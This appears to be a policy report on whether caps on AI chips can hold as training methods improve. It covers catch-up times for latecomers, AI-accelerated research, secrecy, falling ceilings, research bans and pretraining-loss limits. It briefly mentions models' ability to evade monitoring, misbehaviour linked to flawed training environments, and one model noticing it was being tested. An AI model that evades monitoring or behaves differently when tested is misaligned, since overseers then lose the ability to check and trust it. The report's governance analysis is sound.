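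In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those carried over from earlier models in the two series. For each one, he added up the FLOP of all the models that researchers trained for the paper introducing it, including comparison runs. He also recorded the hardware capacity, meaning the combined speed of the chips they used.

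An innovation can need very little total computation but very fast hardware, or the reverse. The experiments for the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight old Nvidia chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. A single H100 could repeat them in about 28 hours at the working speed used so far. ZeRO, a way of spreading the memory that training needs over many chips, took a negligible number of FLOP but needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. It gives mathematically the same result as ordinary training, so nobody had to train a whole model to check it, but testing whether it ran well required many chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP.

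Barnett then estimated that researchers limited to 8 H100s could still have developed about half of these innovations. A limit on total FLOP, equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, gives about the same result. He concludes that caps on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. The calculation overstates the effect of a limit, because researchers with fewer chips could run them for longer. It also treats all innovations as equally valuable, although the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be worth far more than later refinements, was one of those that needed little compute.

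However, new methods are taking more computing power to develop. Leaving out the negligible cases, the FLOP used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4, and the capacity of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. In 90 days, using its chips for nothing else, a latecomer with 10,000 chips could run 31 sets of experiments of that size, the incumbent with 100,000 could run 310, and a holder of 320 could run one. But part of the growth probably occurred because researchers had more chips available, and under a cap they might settle for smaller experiments.

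The most serious omission from these figures is failed experiments. Papers describe what worked, so if nine ideas fail for every one that succeeds, and each takes as much compute to test, the true total is ten times the published one. Barnett also counted only the research that introduced a method, which often leaves out the larger runs that show whether it still works at scale. DeepSeek's published comparisons for V3 took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the rough estimate given earlier, over 10,000 times as much as the Transformer paper's experiments. Eight H100s would need about five years to run DeepSeek's comparisons.

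The catalogue also leaves out post-training and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. It covers only methods that at least one developer described publicly, which a latecomer could have copied. A latecomer would have to rediscover the secret methods, and outsiders don't know how much compute it took to discover them.

### If progress depends on total compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They start from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, METR's time horizon (the length of the tasks that AI systems complete half the time) doubled about every seven months, and the compute used for research and development also grew at a steady rate. Their model links the two:

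Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency factor. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of methods:

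growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Suppose E grows steadily. If A grows too slowly to keep pace, the fraction rises and progress speeds up. If A grows too fast, the fraction falls and progress slows down. Progress therefore settles at the rate where the top and bottom grow equally fast, which makes the growth rate of A equal to λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total, the growth of compute determines everything else:

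growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45. The two steady trends imply that γ is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Small slowdowns add up to long delays in this model. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years.

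To check their model, the researchers compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. As predicted, the time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate in both families, though it levelled off slightly among the largest models. The researchers don't consider this decisive, and the result would fit other theoretical models too. The check tests how training compute affects capability. It doesn't test the claim that matters most for a cap, which is the assumption that experimental compute drives better methods.

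A cap would go further than a slowdown, because E would stop growing altogether. The equation then gives

A(t) = (1 + β × g0 × t)^(1/β)

where g0 is the growth rate at the start and t is the time in years. Methods keep improving, but each gain makes the next one harder and no extra chips make up for it. The table starts from a threefold yearly improvement (a g0 of 1.1) and shows how long a latecomer needs to reach the starting level of an incumbent with ten times its chips. The values of β are illustrations, since the paper reports only the ratio of λ to β.

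| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Yearly improvement after two years | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (β = 0) | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Moderately (β = 0.5) | 1.7-fold | 47 months |
| Quickly (β = 1) | 1.4-fold | 98 months |

Progress in methods depends on researchers' work as well as their chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to their model and find that halving the growth of compute then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They use an earlier estimate that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight, and OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. With the same numbers and no growth in compute, methods would improve only about 1.35-fold a year in the long run. At that rate, a latecomer would need nearly eight years to make up a tenfold difference.

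This conflicts with Barnett's result less than it seems to. Developing one successful method may take very few chips, but developing a steady supply of methods takes a great many, because most of the work goes into ideas that fail and into checking the rest at scale. In one test, Whitfill and colleagues assume, based on Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, that final training takes only a tenth of research compute. Some of the other nine-tenths must be waste that a developer short of chips could cut, so the model probably overstates how much a freeze would slow progress in the first year or two.

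### When AI systems do the research

The main version of the model assumes that compute is the only bottleneck, so it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems make AI progress faster and faster without more chips. Recent evidence from Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)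 reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

Anthropic would have had to speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two to double its overall pace, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose training compute and methods each improve threefold a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth a year. If chips still contribute only a factor of 3, methods have to contribute a factor of 27, or 3 × 3 × 3, which means improving three times as fast as before. Methods come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of 3, or ninefold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gives a very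 uncertain estimate of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues more cautiously that the eightfold rise in code per contributor implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output.

Experiments probably did increase, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, by his calculation. It doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since chips for experiments are a separate input. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

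software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a tenfold rise in labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if research compute stays fixed, and ten times as fast if research compute also rises tenfold. A cap would therefore remove much of the benefit of AI researchers, but enough would remain to make progress faster than the slow rates expected from growth in human staff alone.

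Under the same formula, if the incumbent and the latecomer have equally good human teams, an incumbent with ten times the research chips progresses 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. Once AI systems do all the research, the incumbent also has ten times the labour, and its advantage rises to a factor of ten. That is an upper limit, because copies of a model would duplicate some of each other's work. As Cotra points out, ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. Parrack's estimate for Forethought, which already includes research done by AI systems, implies a factor of only 3.2.

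AI systems that do research also use chips that could run experiments. When AI does all the research, Greenblatt's exponents imply that a developer progresses fastest if it uses 55% of its research chips to run the AI researchers and 45% to run their experiments. A latecomer that split all 10,000 of its chips this way would have 4,500 for experiments and none for customers.

A latecomer could free more of its capped chips for experiments by paying to run its automated researchers on an incumbent's chips, much as in distillation. But the twelvefold speedup reported by Anthropic's staff comes from internal models, and an incumbent might not sell access to such models.

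Fully automated research is still some way off. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Later in November, METR published wider tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved fastest where software can check the answer, as in programming. Training them to choose a research direction is harder because success takes longer to confirm.

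If AI makes code easy to produce before it can judge research ideas well, progress will be limited by how many experiments a team can run. A team that can't tell which of its ideas are promising has to test more of them, which favours the developer with more chips. Good human judgement then becomes more valuable to a latecomer, because it reduces the number of experiments needed.

### How methods reach other developers

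A latecomer doesn't have to find most methods itself. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for its V3 model. The others included Google's Transformer and an OpenAI technique for training models to fill gaps in a text. Developers tend to cite their own work, so DeepSeek's real share may be smaller.

Moonshot AI copied latent attention from DeepSeek, which described the method in its May 2024 paper on V2 and published the parameters of both V2 and V3. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses the same mechanism with half as many attention heads as V3, to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. By then Moonshot AI had the equations, two large models that showed the method worked, and open-source software that could run it. Copying took less than the 14 months between the V2 paper and K2's release, since Moonshot AI must have settled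 on the design well before the release.

A method can be discovered on far fewer chips than are used to validate it, as happened with Muon, the training procedure that DeepSeek used for most of V4. Keller Jordan and a few collaborators developed Muon in late 2024 during a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. In February 2025 Moonshot AI reported that, with two adjustments, Muon needed only about half the compute of the standard procedure in larger models. Moonshot's demonstration model used about 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 10^23 FLOP by the rule of six. That run would have taken about a year on the contest's eight H100s and about seven hours on a latecomer's 10,000 chips. Moonshot AI then used a modified version of Muon for K2, nine months before DeepSeek released its preview of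 V4.

A cap that leaves latecomers thousands of chips would do little to stop them from checking other people's discoveries. Someone with a few dozen chips would be much more limited, because they could invent a method like Muon but would need a larger developer to test it at scale.

Publishing a model's parameters reveals only part of what its developer knows. Anyone can read the number of layers and experts and the form of the attention mechanism from the files, but the files don't contain the training text or show how it was selected. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data saved more compute than better designs did, so the designs, which spread most easily, may be less valuable than the data methods.

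Employees who change jobs can take some unpublished knowledge with them. OpenAI hired Jordan soon after Muon appeared. Yao Shunyu, an OpenAI researcher known for work on AI agents, moved to Tencent in 2025 and became its chief AI scientist. Researchers can't legally take code or documents to a new employer, but they will remember which ideas failed, which can spare the new team months of experiments. The team still needs chips for the remaining experiments, as the delay to Tencent's next model illustrates.

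### What secrecy is worth

Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would help its competitors. It had the right to redact METR's assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted topics. A company might also have commercial or political reasons to withhold such figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. Outsiders therefore can't tell how soon a shortage of chips would slow Anthropic's research, which is what anyone drafting a cap would most need to know.

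The effect of secrecy on catch-up time is simple to work out if the latecomer learns each of the incumbent's methods after a delay of d years:

catch-up time = ln R / ln g + d

R is again the ratio of the incumbent's chip stock to the latecomer's, and g is the yearly efficiency factor. If g is 3, a latecomer with a tenth of the chips needs 25 months to match the effective compute the incumbent had at the start, or 31 months if every method reaches it six months late. With a delay of d years, the incumbent's advantage in effective compute is R × g^d, so a six-month delay raises it from 10 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

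The incumbent's lead may be shorter than six months. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Other developers could focus their experiments once they knew that long reasoning worked and that reinforcement learning could produce it. Methods that leave no visible trace in the product, such as a better way to filter training data, could stay secret for much longer. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get several times as much from their compute as others, and private methods are one possible explanation among several.

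Faster research makes the same delay more valuable to the incumbent. If AI researchers double the pace of progress in methods, a g of 3 becomes 9, and a six-month delay multiplies the incumbent's advantage by 3 instead of 1.7. An incumbent with ten times as many chips then has 30 times the effective compute. A latecomer that publishes its methods, as DeepSeek largely has, imposes no such delay on the incumbent, which can read the papers on the day they appear.

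## How a cap could be adjusted as requirements fall

Drafters could keep a cap from loosening as methods improve by lowering the limit over time, slowing the research that produces better methods, or limiting what models can do instead of how many chips anyone holds. They could also gradually raise latecomers' allowances to match the incumbents'.

### A ceiling that falls on a schedule

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the ceiling has to shrink by the same factor:

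ceiling after t years = starting ceiling / g^t

That means cutting the cap by about 9% a month if g is 3, and by 14% a month if g is 6. The table starts the cap at the incumbent's 100,000 chips, so no one has to give up any chips on the day the treaty takes effect.

| Years after the start | Ceiling if g is 3 | Ceiling if g is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
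| 3 | 3,700 | 460 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 77 |

The ceiling immediately falls below the incumbent's grandfathered stock. Starting from a looser ceiling of 300,000 chips would postpone this by only a year at a g of 3, or about seven months at a g of 6. Waiting for old chips to wear out would also be too slow. If a quarter of the incumbent's chips wear out in the first year and it replaces none, it still has 75,000, more than twice what the ceiling allows at a g of 3, so it would have to scrap working chips.

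If the same ceiling applies to everyone, it narrows and eventually removes the incumbent's advantage. At a g of 3, the ceiling takes 25 months to fall to the latecomer's 10,000 chips. Until then, the incumbent's cuts cancel its gains from better methods, while the latecomer keeps all its chips and gets the full benefit of those methods. After 25 months, both have 10,000 chips and the same effective compute. Under a fixed cap, the latecomer would only have matched the incumbent's starting level by then.

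Other versions of the schedule are much worse for latecomers. If everyone has to give up the same percentage each year, the ratio stays at 10 to 1 and the latecomer's effective compute never grows. If the ceiling falls but the grandfathered stock is exempt, the ratio reaches 30 to 1 after one year and 90 to 1 after two.

Negotiators would also have to choose in advance a value for g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. If they choose 3 and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the effective compute allowed under the cap doubles every year. They could instead adjust the schedule to measured progress, but the companies with the best measurements would lose chips if they reported fast progress.

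Verification gets harder as the ceiling falls. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A hidden stock of 5,000 chips would be a minor violation in the first year, but at a g of 3 it would be larger than any legal stock by the third year. Inspectors would also have to watch owners destroy their surplus chips, because chips reported as scrapped could end up in a secret data centre.

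Countries have agreed to give up working hardware before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. But those treaties set a fixed lower limit for each country, whereas this ceiling would keep falling as long as methods improved. Most of the scrapped chips would also belong to companies. At the H100's 2025 price, the 67,000 chips the incumbent gives up in the first year would have cost about $2 billion, and the company would probably demand compensation.

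Some developers already accept that thresholds have to fall. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety duties on developers whose models take more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering that threshold to 10^25. A tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress if g is 3. It would extend reporting and safety duties to more developers but would not require anyone to give up chips.

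### Limits on research as well as chips

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement that would limit chips and training runs. It would also ban much of the research that makes training more efficient, to try to keep compute requirements from falling in the first place.

| Limit | What it covers | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any cluster of AI chips | Owners must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |
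| 10^22 FLOP | New training runs | Developers need advance approval and may use only listed methods |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of finished models, including those that predate the agreement | Prohibited |
| 10^24 FLOP | New training runs | Prohibited |

The draft sets no cap on holdings, so owners may keep any number of existing chips if they register them within 120 days and accept inspection. Large data centres can stay where they are, remain privately owned and keep running current models. The draft also allows, but does not require, a limit on annual chip production that leaves room for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". Under such a limit, today's unequal distribution of chips would change very little.

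A technical body could propose new thresholds as methods improve. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could block a lower threshold that would hurt its companies.

The research ban is meant to make such revisions rare. Without it, if g is 3, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, and cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of normal progress.

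The ban would cover research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. The draft defines the methods behind frontier models broadly, including model designs, training procedures, and the selection and generation of data. Covering data is important because a ban on model designs alone would not affect the gains from better data, which work out to about 1.5-fold a year in Patel and Han's measurements. The draft allows prompting and other techniques that don't change a model's parameters, and makes exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

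Even a ban that only partly worked could make a fixed limit last much longer. If the ban reduced g from 3 to 1.2, a limit that would have lasted about four years would last 25 years.

#### What happens to secret methods

A freeze on research would preserve some of the incumbents' secrets and destroy the value of others. Any developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show all its code and data to the technical body, which would share information about declared runs with the US and Chinese governments. The run could use only methods on an approved list. An incumbent therefore couldn't use a secret method in a large legal run without revealing it to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up America's technological lead.

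An incumbent could keep running a model it had already trained with secret methods and far more than 10^24 FLOP, while a latecomer could not lawfully train an equally capable one. Even with 100,000 chips, the latecomer might never match the incumbent's starting level, because the same limit on training runs applies to everyone.

Latecomers could still use models whose parameters are already public. The best of these are months behind the best closed models, so the frozen gap in quality might be fairly small. But the gap in how many copies each side could run would remain as large as the gap in chips.

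Incumbents' secret methods would also stay secret for longer. If research stops, a latecomer can't lawfully rediscover them, and the incumbents still have them if the agreement collapses. Publishing every existing method when the agreement starts would remove this advantage, but it would also help anyone planning a secret training run.

#### Enforcing a research ban

Inspectors can count chips, but enforcing a research ban also requires watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the prohibited work, and they propose interviews, whistleblower protections and intelligence gathering. Chip limits alone would not be enough, since Barnett estimated that researchers with eight H100s could have developed about half of the methods he studied, and anyone could own up to 16 of these chips without monitoring.

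Larsen and Dean's alternative is to limit how much compute companies use to improve capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay. In the running example, that cap would leave the incumbent 15,000 chips for this research and the latecomer 1,500, still a ratio of 10 to 1. Giving every developer the same absolute number of research chips would narrow the gap.

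To enforce such a limit, auditors need a workable definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also treat activities that need little computation as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with Barnett's findings. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that companies could evade almost any limit on research by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored chips. Auditors would therefore have to check how companies use all their chips, including those that supposedly serve customers.

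Few governments would ban research today, and Scher and colleagues call doing so "controversial and normally a bad idea". A ban would take away incumbents' chance to pull further ahead and latecomers' cheapest way to catch up. Slowing only the leaders' research would be easier to negotiate, and it would slow latecomers' progress too. The AI Futures Project notes that if American companies made less progress, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal.

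### Limits on capability

A treaty could avoid the problem of falling compute requirements by limiting how capable models may become, because such a limit stays equally strict no matter how few chips are needed to reach it.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers base shared limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone, such as a replacement for today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

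OpenAI reports pretraining loss as log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower score. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 on text from OpenAI's own codebase, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 47% if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. An unreleased model from November scores 0.732.

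Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham fitted a trend in which OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, so any agreement on a limit in this range would have to come quickly.

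Loss is practical because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A test of final capabilities has to wait until the model exists. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they settled on FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

#### Similar loss, different capability

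In a December 2026 reply, Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution but identified three problems with loss as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning. The table gives OpenAI's losses and the scores on Anthropic's capability scale, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
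| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse. For example, they could change how training ends or train for a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. Making the finished product look weaker, by contrast, would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could still be very capable. They expect auditors to notice crude tricks like this, but think experts could honestly disagree about subtler cases.

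His third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers riskier. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic says it runs thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In Anthropic's automated tests, Fable 5.2 misbehaved less than the smaller Haiku 5.5, scoring 2.67 against 3.19. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested.

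Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model divides a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, and another divides it into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.585. Both have a total loss of about 760, so they predict the file equally well, but the second appears much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this.

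#### What a loss limit would do to the incumbents' lead

A shared loss limit would narrow the gap in pretraining. If the incumbent reaches the limit today and has to stop there, a latecomer with a tenth of the chips and the same methods reaches it 25 months later if g is 3. A pause longer than that would eliminate the incumbent's lead in pretraining. But the incumbent could meanwhile use its chips for reinforcement learning. Going from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points with almost no change in loss, and an incumbent with ten times the chips could probably improve much more this way than a latecomer.

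Limiting the capability of finished models would close this loophole. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models, which can score higher than public ones. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. According to 机器之心, both OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

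Unused methods would build up under a loss limit, and anyone who stole them, or a company that broke the agreement, could then advance very quickly. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman predicts that if China stole these methods, the slowdown would probably end. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would do more good than harm, but they would much prefer to combine it with limits on research into pretraining methods.

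Companies may find a loss limit easier to accept than a cap on chips, because nobody has to give up hardware. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea, as Mowshowitz records, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own losses. A treaty would be harder to agree on. Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would judge whether a developer has crossed the limit, and governments would have to let foreign inspectors test unreleased models that might have military uses.

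### Allowances that converge

Under a converging system, a latecomer's allowance would rise on a fixed timetable until it equalled the incumbent's. No published proposal for AI chips appears to contain such a rule, so this version was devised for this report. Climate negotiators have discussed a similar idea called "contraction and convergence", in which countries' emission allowances move towards equal amounts per person while the total falls.

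Suppose the latecomer's allowance rises from 10,000 to 100,000 chips over five years, or about 1.6-fold a year, while the incumbent's stays at 100,000. If g is 3, the latecomer's effective compute grows about 4.8-fold a year. It reaches the incumbent's starting level in 18 months instead of 25, and after five years the latecomer has as many chips as the incumbent. The incumbent's advantage in research speed and in the number of models it can run shrinks as the ratio of its chips to the latecomer's falls.

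But raising allowances makes falling compute requirements a bigger problem. After five years the latecomer has ten times the chips, and its methods are 243 times as efficient. It could also break the treaty much faster. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips, which gives other governments time to react, but only about 29 days on 100,000 chips.

The parties could instead move to equal shares without adding chips. One incumbent with 100,000 chips and ten latecomers with 10,000 each have 200,000 between them, so equal shares would be about 18,000, and the incumbent would lose more than four-fifths of its stock. If the total also had to fall threefold a year to offset better methods, each share would drop below 10,000 in less than seven months. Every latecomer would then have to hold fewer chips than it started with, so a treaty can't fully offset progress at this rate and also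 let latecomers' allowances keep rising.

Rising allowances would be easier to verify than falling ones, because new chips come from a few known factories and inspectors could follow each chip from production to a declared data centre. The next increase could also be available only to latecomers that had passed their inspections. Neither measure would help find stocks hidden before the treaty began.

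Incumbents would have good reason to refuse. Parrack's case for slowing American research depends on America's large lead in compute, which convergence would gradually take away. Latecomers might also doubt that the incumbent would stay in the treaty until they caught up, so they would probably want large increases early.

A frozen ratio has political risks too. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A state limited to a tenth as many chips as its rival might also leave an agreement once it could make enough of its own.
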